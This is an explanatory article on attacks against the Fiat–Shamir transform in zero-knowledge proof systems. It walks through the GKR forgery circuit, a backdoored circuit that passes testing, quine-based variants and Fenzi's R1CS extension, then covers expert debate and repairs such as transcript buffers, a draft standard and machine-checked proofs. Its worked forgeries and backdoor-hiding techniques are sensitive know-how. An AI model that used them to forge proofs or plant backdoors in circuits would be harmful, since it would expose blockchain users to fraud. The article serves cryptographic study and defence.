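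In each of these examples, the forger can't choose the challenge but can supply something that anticipates it: a message that describes the hash function, a program that computes it, or a string that contains its output. The designers had to build each protocol so that such an input would help the forger. Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way" (*Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, 2025). Many programmers therefore assumed that real protocols were safe.

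But modern proof systems do have such a place. Khovratovich and colleagues contrast them with the identification schemes of the 1980s and 1990s, each of which proved one specific kind of statement about numbers. A general-purpose system can prove statements about any computation, including the evaluation of a hash function.

### Choosing a real target

The attack began with a bounty that, according to Quanta Magazine, the Ethereum Foundation planned to offer to anyone who could break the Fiat–Shamir transform with the popular hash function Poseidon, in a protocol of the attacker's choice. In October 2024 the foundation asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the announcement. Rothblum thought the wording was too loose, because contrived protocols that fail with every hash function had been known for decades. The foundation's cryptographers did not know about that work.

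Rothblum then started working with two of them, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov. Soukhanov suggested attacking a system based on GKR, a protocol that Rothblum's brother Guy had helped devise. The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* notes that the designers of GKR never recommended using it with the Fiat–Shamir transform and hinted that doing so might cause problems, but did not demonstrate any.

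### From the output back to the input

GKR is an interactive proof in the strict sense, for a circuit whose inputs the verifier knows. Designers add a commitment so that the prover can use a private witness, then apply the Fiat–Shamir transform to remove the interaction. Thaler presents this combination as one general way to build short non-interactive arguments.

The circuit's gates form layers, and the number of layers is its depth. The argument works backwards from the output:

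1. The prover specifies a circuit C, and the verifier stores its digest ⟨C⟩, a short hash of the circuit's description.

2. The prover sends the public input x, the claimed output y, and α = comm(w), a commitment to the witness w.

3. The verifier picks a random point r. In the non-interactive version, r = h(⟨C⟩, x, y, α), where h is the hash function.

4. The verifier turns the claimed output into a polynomial, called its multilinear extension, and computes the value of this polynomial at r.

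5. The prover reduces the claim about that value to a claim about the layer before it in the computation, then to one about the layer before that, and so on. Each reduction uses further challenges, which also come from the hash in the non-interactive version.

6. The last claim is about the inputs. The verifier computes the contribution of x itself, and the prover uses the commitment α to show that the contribution of w is correct.

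This design saves the prover a lot of work because it has to commit only to the witness, not to every value inside the circuit.

The multilinear extension of a list of two numbers, (y₀, y₁), is the straight line that has the value y₀ at 0 and y₁ at 1:

ŷ(X) = y₀·(1 − X) + y₁·X

For example, the extension of (9, 25) is 9 + 16X. A list of four numbers needs two variables, eight numbers need three, and about a million need 20. The polynomial reproduces the list when every variable is 0 or 1, and no variable appears squared or to a higher power.

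The extension lets the verifier compare two lists at a single point. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so modulo 101, the extensions of a false two-entry output and the true one agree at no more than one of the 101 possible points. The verifier doesn't know the true output, so it needs the layer-by-layer reduction to check the value at r.

Take a layer that squares the two values below it, and suppose those values are v = (3, 5). The output is (9, 25). If r = 10, the verifier computes ŷ(10) = 9 + 160 = 169, which is 68 modulo 101. This value depends on the layer below through

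ŷ(10) = −9·v̂(0)² + 10·v̂(1)²

where v̂(B) = 3 + 2B is the extension of v. The right-hand side is the sum of the values at 0 and 1 of the polynomial

g(B) = (19B − 9)·v̂(B)²

The sumcheck protocol, which Jolt also uses, reduces this sum to a claim about one point. The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 68. The verifier picks another random point, say 4, and computes g(4) = 27. The prover claims that v̂(4) = 11, and the verifier checks that 67·11² is 27 modulo 101. The claim that ŷ(10) = 68 has become a claim about the layer below, that v̂(4) = 11. Most gates combine two different values, so this step normally leaves two claims, which the protocol merges into one before continuing.

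If the claim about the output layer is false, it almost certainly leads to a false claim about the next layer, and so on down to the inputs, where the check against the commitment fails. A cheating prover therefore needs just one lucky challenge that turns a false claim into a true one, because it can then complete the remaining steps honestly.

### The one point where a lie passes

Suppose that a circuit's true output is (37, 36) and the prover claims it is (0, 0). The extension of the true output is

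37·(1 − X) + 36·X = 37 − X

and the extension of the claimed output is zero everywhere. They agree only at X = 37:

| Output | Extension | Value at X = 37 | Value at X = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true: (37, 36) | 37 − X | 0 | 88 |
| claimed: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If r is 50, the prover has to defend the false claim that the extension is 0 there, when its value is −13, or 88 modulo 101. If r is 37, the claim is true, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

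*How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* calls such a point a "weak challenge" and considers how a forger might try to exploit one. The forger can't force the hash to produce a particular r, but could compute r first and then change the circuit or its inputs so that r becomes the weak challenge. If r is 37, the forger could rewrite the circuit to output (37, 36), or put 37 into the public input or the witness. Complete hashing defeats all these attempts, because each edit also changes the challenge, for example from 37 to 50.

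The forger therefore needs a circuit that outputs the right numbers even though the forger did not know them when writing it.

### Building the circuit

Khovratovich and colleagues call their circuit C*. It has no public input. It takes a witness w and does the following:

1. It treats w as a circuit digest.

2. It computes the commitment α = comm(w).

3. It computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).

4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

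The two numbers that C* outputs always differ by 1, so they can't both be zero. The forger nevertheless claims to know a witness for which C* outputs (0, 0). Anyone who reads the circuit can see that no such witness exists.

To prove it anyway, the forger uses the digest of C* as the witness. Suppose that arithmetic is modulo 101, the digest of C* is 58, the commitment to 58 is 71, and h(58, (0, 0), 71) = 37. Given the witness 58, the circuit computes γ = 37 and outputs (37, 36). A real digest is much longer, and a 256-bit digest would need two field elements if each holds 128 bits.

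The verifier derives its challenge from the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment, so it computes h(58, (0, 0), 71) and also gets 37. The extensions of the true and claimed outputs agree only at this point. When the verifier evaluates the extension of (0, 0) there, it gets 0, which is also the correct value for the true output. For the rest of the proof, the forger does what an honest prover would do with the witness 58, so every later claim is true and the proof passes.

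The first reduction shows where the lie has gone. For any challenge r, the extension of the circuit's true output is

γ·(1 − r) + (γ − 1)·r = γ − r

The claim that this equals 0 is therefore the same as the claim that γ = r. With r = 37, the forger only has to prove that the circuit computed 37 as the hash of 58, (0, 0) and 71. That is true, so the forger can prove it honestly through the remaining layers. The resulting proof correctly establishes the value of a hash, but not that the output was (0, 0), which is what the verifier needed to check.

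The attack succeeds with probability 1, and the forger does about as much work as an honest prover.

### Why the definition isn't circular

C* has to compute the challenge, which depends on the circuit's digest, so it seems that C* would have to contain its own digest. But writing the digest into the circuit would change the circuit's description, and therefore its digest.

The forger gets around this by supplying the digest as the witness. The description of C* contains the code of comm and h and the constant (0, 0), but not the numbers 58 or 37. The forger can therefore write the circuit first, then hash its description to get 58, commit to 58 to get 71, and hash these values to get 37. With another witness, C* would compute a hash unrelated to the challenge, and the forgery would fail.

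Barak's protocol avoided circularity in a similar way, because the program received the commitment as an input instead of containing it. But Barak's protocol had a special rule for accepting such a program, while the GKR-based argument has no rule about hash functions and handles C* like any other circuit.

The attack also depends on the prover committing only to the witness, and not to the values computed inside the circuit. This reduces the prover's work, but it leaves γ, which is one of those intermediate values, outside the commitment α. If the prover had to commit to every value in the circuit before receiving the challenge, the commitment would have to include γ. Since γ is a hash of the commitment, the forger would have to know each of them before it could compute the other. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on protocols in which the prover commits to all of these values,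 but they caution that such attacks may exist.

### Against a live verifier

The same circuit is almost useless against a live verifier. The forger has to send the circuit, the claim (0, 0) and the commitment 71 before the verifier draws r at random. The circuit still computes γ = 37, because it hashes the same values. The forger can pass in the same way only if the verifier draws 37, which happens with probability 1/101 in the example and about 2⁻¹²⁸ in a field of realistic size. If the verifier draws 50, the forger has to prove that γ = 50, meaning that the hash of 58, (0, 0) and 71 is 50. This is false, so the later checks will almost certainly fail.

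The attack doesn't contradict the security proofs in the random oracle model either, because a random oracle has no code to put in step 3 of the circuit. A forger could copy some of the oracle's answers into the circuit, but copying the answer it needs would change the digest, and therefore the query it needs answered. With a real hash function, the forger can build the published code into the circuit before knowing which answer it will need.

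This is also why a better hash function wouldn't help. The forger doesn't find a collision, invert the function or predict its output without computing it. If the verifier replaced SHA-256 with another public function, the forger could write a new circuit with that function in step 3, as long as the proof system allowed circuits deep enough to compute it.

### What Theorem 1 states

That last condition is part of the formal result. Let d_h be the depth of an arithmetic circuit that computes h, and let d_comm be the depth of one that computes the commitment. Theorem 1 says that the non-interactive GKR-based argument is not adaptively sound for circuits of depth

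d = d_h + d_comm + O(1)

Here O(1) is a fixed number of extra layers for steps such as the subtraction in γ − 1. The two depths add because C* must finish computing α before hashing it. For example, if the commitment took 50 layers and the hash took 200, the circuit would need just over 250. The theorem applies to every hash function and every commitment scheme of the required type that a circuit can compute. This includes functions that work on bits, like SHA-256, because additions and multiplications can simulate bit operations.

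The theorem does not apply to a system that only accepts circuits too shallow to compute h, because C* is too deep for that system. Some countermeasures rely on this depth limit.

Theorem 1 breaks adaptive soundness but not non-adaptive soundness, because the forger must know the code of h and comm to write C*, and so has to choose the statement last. If the two sides had agreed on a circuit before anyone chose the hash function, the forger could not have tailored the circuit to it. Khovratovich and colleagues also attack circuits fixed in advance, but those attacks are less practical or need further assumptions.

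The interactive protocol remains sound, as does the original GKR proof without a witness, as long as a live verifier supplies the challenges. The theorem leaves open the conjecture that one hash function works for every three-message proof in the strict sense, because GKR takes many more than three messages and the commitment to the witness turns it into an argument.

How much the attack adds to the earlier counterexamples is disputed. The results of Barak and of Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out a theorem that covers every argument. The new result rules out a narrower theorem, which many people would have expected to be true, about one standard argument that real systems use. The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (September 2025) therefore gives the attack too much credit when it says the attack makes general security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform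 impossible. The post also describes the setting as slightly less weird than before but still highly contrived. That is fair to C*, which nobody would write for an honest purpose, but the proof system was not contrived. A user of a general-purpose proof system can reject a strange protocol by choosing a different one, but may still receive a strange circuit from the prover.

C* itself is of little use for fraud, because it only hashes its input and its false output, (0, 0), has no value to anyone. A verifier who insisted on reading the circuit would have no reason to accept it. To profit from the attack, a forger would have to hide the same calculation inside a circuit that does something useful. Khovratovich and colleagues show that this is possible.

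## How far the attack reaches

In their Theorem 2, Khovratovich and colleagues hide the calculation of C* inside a useful circuit. Their algorithm takes an ordinary circuit C, a public input x* and an output y* of the forger's choice, and returns a new circuit D and a proof. D has the same output as C on every input, but the verifier of the non-interactive GKR-based argument accepts the proof that D can output y* on x*, even if no witness makes it do so.

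The original circuit must be "admissible", meaning that its witness is at least as long as a circuit digest. The attack requires this because the forger again uses a digest as the witness. Digests are short, so most circuits that work on private data qualify.

### Rewriting a circuit without changing its outputs

Suppose C takes a public number x and a private number w. It outputs 1 if w is a factor of x other than 1 and x, and 0 otherwise. For x = 91 and w = 7 it outputs 1, because 91 = 7·13. For x = 97, which is prime, it outputs 0 for every w. The forger wants to prove that it knows such a factor of 97, so x* is 97 and y* is 1.

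The forger adds a small gadget, called IF-THEN-ELSE, to the end of the circuit. The gadget takes four numbers and computes

(a − b)·(c − d) + d

If a equals b, the result is d. If a is one more than b, the result is c. The whole circuit D does the following:

1. It computes y = C(x, w), the honest output.

2. It treats w as a circuit digest, computes α = comm(w), and hashes w, x*, y* and α to get the first challenge.

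3. It simulates the part of the GKR proof that deals with the gadget, computing both the prover's messages and the hashed challenges, as if the gadget's inputs were (0, 0, y, y*). The simulation ends at a random point, and γ is the first coordinate of that point.

4. It feeds (γ, γ − 1, y, y*) into the gadget and outputs the result.

Since γ is one more than γ − 1, the gadget always returns y. D therefore has the same outputs as C, and the long calculation in steps 2 and 3 never affects them.

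The forger commits to the digest of D as its witness. Suppose the digest is 58. This isn't a factor of 97, so the true output is 0, but the forger claims that it is 1. GKR works backwards from the output, so the proof starts with the gadget, and here the forger pretends that the gadget's inputs were (0, 0, 0, 1). The gadget would output 1 for those inputs, so the forger can answer every challenge as an honest prover would. The verifier hashes the same values that D hashed in step 3, so the real exchange ends at the same point as the simulated one, say (37, 5).

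The forger now has to get back to what the circuit really computed. Since γ is 37, the real inputs of the gadget were (37, 36, 0, 1). The multilinear extension of four numbers has two variables, here s and t, and arithmetic is again modulo 101:

| Inputs of the gadget | Its output | Extension | Value at (37, 5) | Value at (50, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real: (37, 36, 0, 1) | 0 | (37 − s)·(1 − t) + s·t | 84 | 100 |
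| pretended: (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | s·t | 84 | 48 |

The two extensions differ by (37 − s)·(1 − t), which is zero whenever s is 37. The verifier's remaining task is to check the claim that the extension equals 84 at (37, 5). This claim also holds for the real inputs, so the forger can prove it honestly through the remaining layers. If the circuit has more than one output, the difference has more factors like 1 − t, but γ − s is always a factor. D sets γ to the first coordinate of the point where the exchange ends, so the difference is always zero there.

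D can compute γ without circularity because the simulation uses zeros in place of γ and γ − 1. As in the basic attack, the witness contains D's digest, so the forger can finish writing D before computing the digest.

The price is a deeper circuit. If C has depth d and ℓ outputs, D has depth

d + d_comm + O(d_h·log ℓ)

The last term is larger than in the basic attack because the simulation has to compute many hashes in sequence, and their number grows with log ℓ. For example, with 1,024 outputs and a 200-layer hash, the simulation adds a fixed multiple of 10·200 = 2,000 layers.

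As described, D has x* and y* written into it, so it can help prove only one false statement. But D could hash its public input in step 2 instead of x*. The outputs would still be correct, and the forger could then use the same circuit to "prove" that any prime has a factor.

### What testing can't find

Testing D will never reveal a wrong answer. Even on the forger's own input, with x = 97 and w = 58, D correctly outputs 0, and the false output appears only in the proof. D and C compute the same function, so proving their equivalence wouldn't help either. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that soundness here depends on how a circuit is implemented as well as on which function it computes.

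Someone who reads D has a better chance. In the simple version above, they may notice that γ − (γ − 1) is always 1. A compiler that simplified this expression would turn the gadget into a plain copy of y and could then delete the code that computes γ. But a forger can use obfuscation tools, which rewrite a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Khovratovich and colleagues cite these tools as a reason to take extreme care with any complex circuit.

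Khovratovich and colleagues say their attack does not appear to apply to proof systems that use GKR only for a narrow task with a very simple circuit, such as multiplying a long list of numbers together. The obvious circuit for this multiplies the numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, so a list of eight numbers takes three layers. Their reason is that this circuit is well known, so code for a hash function would be conspicuous in it. They don't prove that these uses of GKR are safe from other attacks.

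### Circuits fixed in advance

Both C* and D contain the code of the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues show that a verifier who rejects every circuit containing this code is still open to attack if the circuit can run a program supplied by the prover. The prover can then put the hash function in the program, which is part of the witness.

Another circuit simulates a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. It takes a program as its witness, runs it for up to a fixed number of steps, interprets the result as a number γ, and outputs (γ, γ − 1). As in C*, the output can never be (0, 0), so the claim that some program produces it is false.

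The forger needs a program whose result equals the verifier's challenge. The verifier computes the challenge from the circuit's digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment to the witness. The circuit is fixed, so the forger can copy its digest into the program. But the witness is the program itself, so the program has to compute a commitment to its own text.

Programs that reproduce their own text are called quines. The following instruction works in the same way:

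Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program can reconstruct its own code in the same way and use the text in a further calculation instead of printing it. The forger's program reconstructs its text, commits to it, hashes the commitment together with the digest and (0, 0), and returns the result as γ. This is the verifier's challenge, so the rest of the forgery works as it did for C*. A standard theorem of computability theory guarantees that such a program exists for any calculation on its own text, and the program is longer than the code for that calculation by only a constant factor.

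The circuit does not depend on the choice of hash function or commitment scheme, as long as it allows enough steps to compute them. The forgery would still work if the circuit were fixed before the hash function was chosen, so it breaks non-adaptive soundness, which the basic attack left intact. However, the circuit is extremely deep because it has to simulate every step of a general-purpose machine as it computes a commitment and a hash. Khovratovich and colleagues describe the construction only in outline and note that it is not efficient.

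The other version is more efficient but requires the commitment scheme to be additively homomorphic. Here the witness has two parts, a description of a smaller circuit and the input for that circuit. The large circuit is again fixed, and it evaluates the smaller circuit on the input. Because the scheme is additively homomorphic, the commitment to the whole witness is the sum of the commitments to its parts.

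Suppose, for example, that the commitment to an input u and a circuit description v is 3u + 7v modulo 101. (Unlike this one, a real scheme would hide the values and stop the prover from changing them.) If the description of the forger's circuit is v = 20, its share of the commitment is 7·20 = 140 ≡ 39. The forger passes 39 as the input u. The smaller circuit computes the input's share, 3·39 = 117 ≡ 16, and adds 39 to get 55. This matches the verifier's commitment, 3·39 + 7·20 = 257 ≡ 55. The smaller circuit has computed the commitment to the whole witness without containing its own description, and it can hash this commitment to get the challenge.

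Commitments based on elliptic curves have this property, and those based on lattices have a weaker form that is sufficient. FRI commits to polynomials using only hash functions, and Khovratovich and colleagues could not attack schemes based on it as directly. But many FRI-based protocols handle several polynomials together, and their commitment is a list of separate hashes. The forger can pass the hash of one part as an input to another, so the attack works on these protocols too. The theorem is stated informally, with only a sketch of a proof. If it holds in general, a designer must ensure that nobody can express the commitment and the hash as a calculation on any small part of the witness. Khovratovich and colleagues think this probably leaves only circuits of limited depth and circuits with very restricted data flow.

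zkVMs are designed to run arbitrary programs, so a fixed circuit that runs any program the prover supplies is not especially unusual. The attacks still require that, as in GKR, the prover commits to the witness but not to the intermediate values.

### Statements generated by a program

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems whose statements are generated by running a program. It appeared at the end of August, nineteen months after the attack on GKR.

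Many proof systems work on a list of equations called a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS). In each equation, the product of two sums of variables equals a third sum. Developers usually don't write these equations by hand, since there can be thousands of them. They write a program, and either a compiler or the program itself generates the equations. The prover then shows that it knows values for the variables that satisfy all of them.

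The designer of such a system has to decide whether to hash the program or the equations. Although the program determines the equations, Fenzi shows that hashing the program isn't enough if the forger writes it and the conversion to equations is "expressive enough". The forger's program can then take the challenge into account when it generates the equations.

Schnorr's proof can illustrate the idea, although it is much simpler than the systems Fenzi attacks. Suppose that the prover claims to know the exponent of whatever number a certain program prints, and that the challenge is c = H(program, A). In the forgery against the weak transform, the forger chose A = 13 and f = 9, got c = 4 from the hash, and solved for the key 18. Here it can't just write 18 into the program after learning c, because this would change the program and therefore c. Instead, it writes a program that contains 13 and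 9, reconstructs its own text as a quine does, computes c, and prints the solution of

2⁹ = 13·Xᶜ

If c is 4, the program prints the key 18, and the proof (4, 9) is valid for that key even though the forger doesn't know the exponent of 18. The hash covers the whole program and the commitment, but the key is still the solution of an equation that contains the challenge.

The attacks work on every protocol that lets a cheating prover finish a convincing transcript before the statement is fixed. In the example, the forger chooses A and f before the program prints a key. Fenzi shows that variants of two published R1CS systems, Spartan and Aurora, meet this condition. Dao and colleagues had already attacked Spartan implementations that used the weak transform. Aurora uses hash-based commitments.

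The extension matters because it doesn't seem to rely on GKR's shortcut. In an R1CS system, the prover normally commits to the values of all variables, including intermediate ones. The forger avoids this by computing the hash while the equations are being generated, a step the prover doesn't have to commit to.

Fenzi's repair is to derive the first challenge from the generated statement instead of the program. In the Schnorr example, this gives c = H(18, 13). A cheating program would have to find a number X that satisfies the equation when c is itself a hash of X, which is the same problem every forger faces under the strong transform. Fenzi proves that, with this change, forging a proof about a generated statement is no easier than forging one in the underlying protocol, where the statement doesn't come from a program.

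If the underlying protocol is unsound, the repair can't make it sound. In the attack on GKR, for instance, the verifier already hashes a digest of the circuit, so there is nothing more specific to hash. The repair may also take work, because the verifier, or somebody it trusts, has to generate and hash the equations, which can be much longer than the program.

### Looking for a weakness in Poseidon

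All these attacks work with any hash function, because the forger only has to run it. A different kind of attack would exploit the structure of one particular function. The most obvious candidate is Poseidon, the function in the Ethereum Foundation's planned bounty. Poseidon uses only additions and multiplications over a finite field, so computing it inside a proof takes little work. The same structure might also make Poseidon easier to combine with the verifier's equations.

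Suppose the hash of a number v were v² + 1, and the verifier accepted v if v times its hash equaled 30. A forger could combine the two conditions into v³ + v = 30 and find the solution v = 3. The real hash function has many rounds, which typically raise numbers to the fifth power. After ten rounds, the equation can have a degree of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

In *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026) tried several attacks of this kind. They wrote the verifier's checks and versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds as one system of polynomial equations, and used Gröbner bases to look for solutions. Some attacks targeted three-message proofs like Schnorr's. Others were meant to get a polynomial of too high a degree past checks like those in FRI, which are supposed to ensure that a committed polynomial has a low degree. They also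 examined ways of biasing the challenges by retrying.

Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no meaningful forgeries. Even with heavily weakened versions of Poseidon, their computations did not find solutions for random instances of the equations. They describe this as negative evidence for several natural lines of attack on systems that hash the whole transcript. Limited computing power was part of the difficulty, however, so the failed search doesn't show that no solutions exist. The result also has little bearing on the attack on GKR, where the forger chooses the circuit and doesn't need to solve any equations about the hash.

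### How much it matters in practice

Experts agree that the attack on GKR is correct but disagree about how dangerous it is. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the paper theoretically exciting but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Researchers had published dozens of papers on odd cases where the Fiat–Shamir transform fails, and Schneier thought that extending such attacks to "natural" situations was a completely different problem.

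Justin Thaler gave Quanta Magazine a more specific reason for doubt, saying that people were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious code because others would probably be more efficient. In Theorem 2, D is indeed larger than C, because it has to compute a commitment and a series of hashes that C doesn't need. But Thaler's argument assumes that somebody compares several programs for the same task, and the extra work may not stand out in a program that is already large. Thaler also said that the lack of clarity about the danger was worrying.

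In a July 2025 message in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, Gjøsteen (2025), a cryptographer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, suggested that the result might mean everything is more or less fine as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function. Gjøsteen wasn't sure of this reading but thought that the attack might not break anything in use. Gjøsteen then asked how anyone could know that the choices were independent, and answered sarcastically that everyone in the field was an expert and there were no crooks. Gjøsteen added that the paper has no bearing on traditional uses of the transform. A Schnorr signature, for example, doesn't involve a circuit.

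Other cryptographers were more worried. Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems. Complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might be able to slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Canetti thought it was "probably a pretty serious attack". Eylon Yogev, a cryptographer at Bar-Ilan University, believed the attack could easily be used to steal money. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call the result particularly alarming because it threatens systems that already secure blockchain networks. One of these is Polyhedra's proof system, Expander, which the company quickly patched after Khovratovich and colleagues warned it in January 2025.

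The strongest reason to expect trouble outside contrived examples is that honest circuits often contain the hash function too. *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives the example of a recursive proof. A thousand servers each check a thousand transactions and prove that they did so correctly. Another server then checks all thousand proofs and produces one short proof that it did, which covers all million transactions. To check a non-interactive proof, the last server has to recompute the proof's challenges, so the server's circuit must include the Fiat–Shamir hash function.

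An auditor of a recursive system therefore can't treat the hash function's presence in a circuit as a sign of fraud. The usual security argument, which models the hash function as a random oracle, doesn't cover such a system either. A random oracle has no code for the last server's circuit to include, so recursive proofs can't exist in the random oracle model, as *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025) points out.

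Still, a circuit needs more than the hash function to be exploitable. D also has to turn the result into γ and γ − 1 and feed both into the gadget. A circuit that only checks other proofs doesn't need to do this, and nobody has published an attack on a recursive circuit written for an honest purpose.

Green describes the attack as real, "albeit wildly contrived", and considers three levels of danger. In the mildest case, the attack only moves the backdoor from the proof system into an application program. This would affect only that program's users, who should have been auditing it anyway. In the second case, auditors can't find the backdoor even if they know what to look for, perhaps because it is obfuscated or because it sits several layers down in a recursive proof and they have only a hash of the program. In the worst case, a malicious program anywhere in a tree of recursive proofs would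 make the honest programs in that tree insecure. Green doesn't think this could happen, but notes that no security proof rules it out.

Theorem 2 falls between the first two cases. The backdoor is in the application program. Testing can't reveal it, but a careful reader can find it unless the forger has disguised the code well. None of the published attacks reaches the third case.

The two camps also want different kinds of evidence. A forged proof about a circuit that somebody had written for an ordinary purpose would answer Schneier's objection, and a theft would answer it even more clearly. Neither has happened publicly. Fenzi's attack, which came a year after Schneier's post, applies to a second family of proof systems, but it too needs a program written by the forger. A lack of new attacks does little to reassure the worried cryptographers. Ron Rothblum told Quanta Magazine that if the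 current attack fails against a modified system, that doesn't rule out other attacks. They want a security proof that still holds when the circuit can compute the hash.

Specifying who chooses the circuit resolves much of this disagreement. If the verifier writes the circuit, or compiles it with a trusted compiler from source code it has read, the forger cannot insert the gadget. If the prover supplies a large compiled circuit, Theorem 2 already applies, and the verifier has no test that would detect the fraud.

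Designers still make GKR non-interactive with the Fiat–Shamir transform, the combination that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. According to *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on proofs about machine-learning models, this is standard in that field. Some researchers have become more careful about what they claim. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a soundness proof, partly checked by computer, for a GKR system whose circuits compute hashes because it proves updates to a tree of hashes. The proof covers only the version with a live verifier, and the paper cites the attack to explain why the Fiat–Shamir transform is delicate for such systems.

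In the short term, Thaler was more worried about implementation bugs than about the new attack, and events have so far supported this view. The flaws that OtterSec disclosed in six systems in March 2026 were all implementation bugs. One was in Jolt, from a16z, where Thaler works. Another was in Expander, disclosed about thirteen months after Khovratovich and colleagues had warned Polyhedra of their attack.

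## Repairs and what they guarantee

Expander needed two repairs about a year apart. One limited what its circuits can compute, to stop the attack on GKR, and the other added the missing public inputs to its hash. Neither would have fixed the other problem, because the attack on GKR works even with complete hashing, and limiting circuits doesn't stop a forger from solving for an unhashed value.

### Why programmers keep leaving values out

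Incomplete hashing has recurred for more than a decade. A timeline by ZKProof, a group that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, lists Fiat–Shamir problems that reviews found in the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2018 and the blockchain Coda in 2020, both before Frozen Heart.

OtterSec partly blames how cryptographers write papers. A paper usually describes the interactive protocol, in which the order of the messages stops the prover from changing values it has already sent, and proves that version secure. Programmers then have to work out what to hash, often without fully understanding the protocol.

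Dividing a proof system into modules makes this harder. A sumcheck module, for example, may receive a claimed total from another part of the program. The programmer of each part can assume that the other part hashes the total, leaving it unhashed. OtterSec calls this the "hot potato" problem.

Developers also compete on speed, and hashing takes time, so they look for values they can safely leave out of the hash. Some exist, such as the commitments written into Linea's verifier, which the prover could not change. But a developer has to understand every protocol in the system to be sure that an omission is safe.

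Ordinary tests don't reveal that a value was left out of the hash. If the prover and the verifier both omit it, they still compute the same challenges, and every honest proof passes. Random changes to a proof are unlikely to expose the bug either. In the small example given earlier, the verifier accepted an unhashed v if 7v + 30 was divisible by 101. Changing v from 39 to 40 gives 310, which isn't divisible by 101, so the verifier correctly rejects the altered proof. A better test for this bug would change each value in turn and confirm that every later challenge changes.

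### A buffer that hashes every message

A library can prevent omissions by giving the prover a single operation for sending messages, which adds each message to both the proof and the transcript. The prover generates each challenge by hashing the current transcript. The verifier reads the messages in the same order, and each read adds the message to the verifier's own transcript. Halo2, a library for PlonK-style proofs, works this way.

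In Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M and Ceno, the unhashed values were part of the proof, so a buffer that carried the whole proof would have hashed them. Binius64 already used such a buffer but still omitted its public inputs from the transcript. The verifier already had them, so the prover had no reason to send them through the buffer.

The buffer therefore protects only what passes through it. The programmer still has to hash the statement explicitly, before drawing the first challenge.

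### A standard in progress

There is no finished general standard for the transform yet. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is a draft of one for the Crypto Forum Research Group, which is affiliated with the body that sets internet standards. The November 2, 2026 version is still a work in progress, and the final document will be informational.

Under the draft, the prover and verifier first hash a 32-byte session identifier and the statement, then add the prover's messages one by one. Each challenge is

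cᵢ = H(session, statement, a₁, …, aᵢ)

The session identifier specifies the protocol, the encoding and the application, so that nobody can reuse a proof from one application in another. The draft requires hashing the statement and warns that parts of it are easy to overlook, such as the generators of a group, one of which sVote's decryption proof left out, or the number of variables in a sumcheck.

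The encoding must be prefix-free, which means no encoded value is the beginning of another. Writing each value's length in front of it, as in the fix for TSSHOCK, is enough. The pair "12" and "3" then becomes 21213, and the pair "1" and "23" becomes 11223.

Orrù and Yun also recommend hashing each message in the same function call that writes or reads it, citing flaws in gnark and Plonky3. They suggest testing verifiers with damaged proofs, but such tests can miss an incomplete hash, as the example with 39 and 40 shows. The draft's published test data may be more useful here because it includes sample inputs with the correct results. A programmer who forgot to hash the statement would get different numbers, even if the prover and verifier agreed.

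Orrù and Alessandro Chiesa have written spongefish, a Rust library that applies the transform. IACR's *News item* (2025) on the accompanying paper says the paper's analysis gives concrete security bounds that designers can use to choose parameters. According to Docs.rs' *spongefish 0.7.2*, the library is compatible with the draft's format. It requires a protocol identifier and a statement, and programmers must explicitly opt out if they don't want a session identifier. But software can't check whether the programmer has supplied the whole statement. The documentation leaves developers to choose these values appropriately and to encode the statement in a prefix-free way.

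Some papers now list what to hash. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for verifying the output of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Before each challenge, the prototype hashes the description of every operation, all the commitments and the prover's messages, in a fixed order and with labels. It also hashes public fields such as the request identifier and the commitment to the model's weights. Reviewers can check this list against the verifier's equations for anything missing.

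All these measures aim at complete hashing, and their security arguments still depend on the random oracle model. Docs.rs' *spongefish 0.7.4* says the library "believes in random oracles". Orrù and Yun do not cite the attack on GKR. They present being able to recompute challenges efficiently inside a circuit as an advantage, which it is for recursive proofs, but it would also make a circuit like C* easier to build.

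### Machine-checked proofs

Even with a good standard, a programmer can make mistakes. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, could rule out many of these mistakes. For a non-interactive verifier, this would require proofs that the interactive protocol is sound, that the transform preserves soundness, and that the software matches the protocol.

Jinwook Kim's *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* covers much of the first part for one application, a system that checks updates to a tree of hashes. The proof assistant Isabelle checks a bound on how often a false claim can survive passage through the circuit's layers. It also checks that, when the verifier encodes the witness itself, the circuit accepts exactly the valid updates, assuming the circuit computes hashes correctly. The formal proof is 11,112 lines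 long and has no gaps or added axioms.

The full bound is easy to calculate. If the circuit has 2^s₀ outputs and reads 2^sᵢ values at layer i, an invalid update passes with probability at most

(s₀ + Σ(8sᵢ + 1))/p⁴

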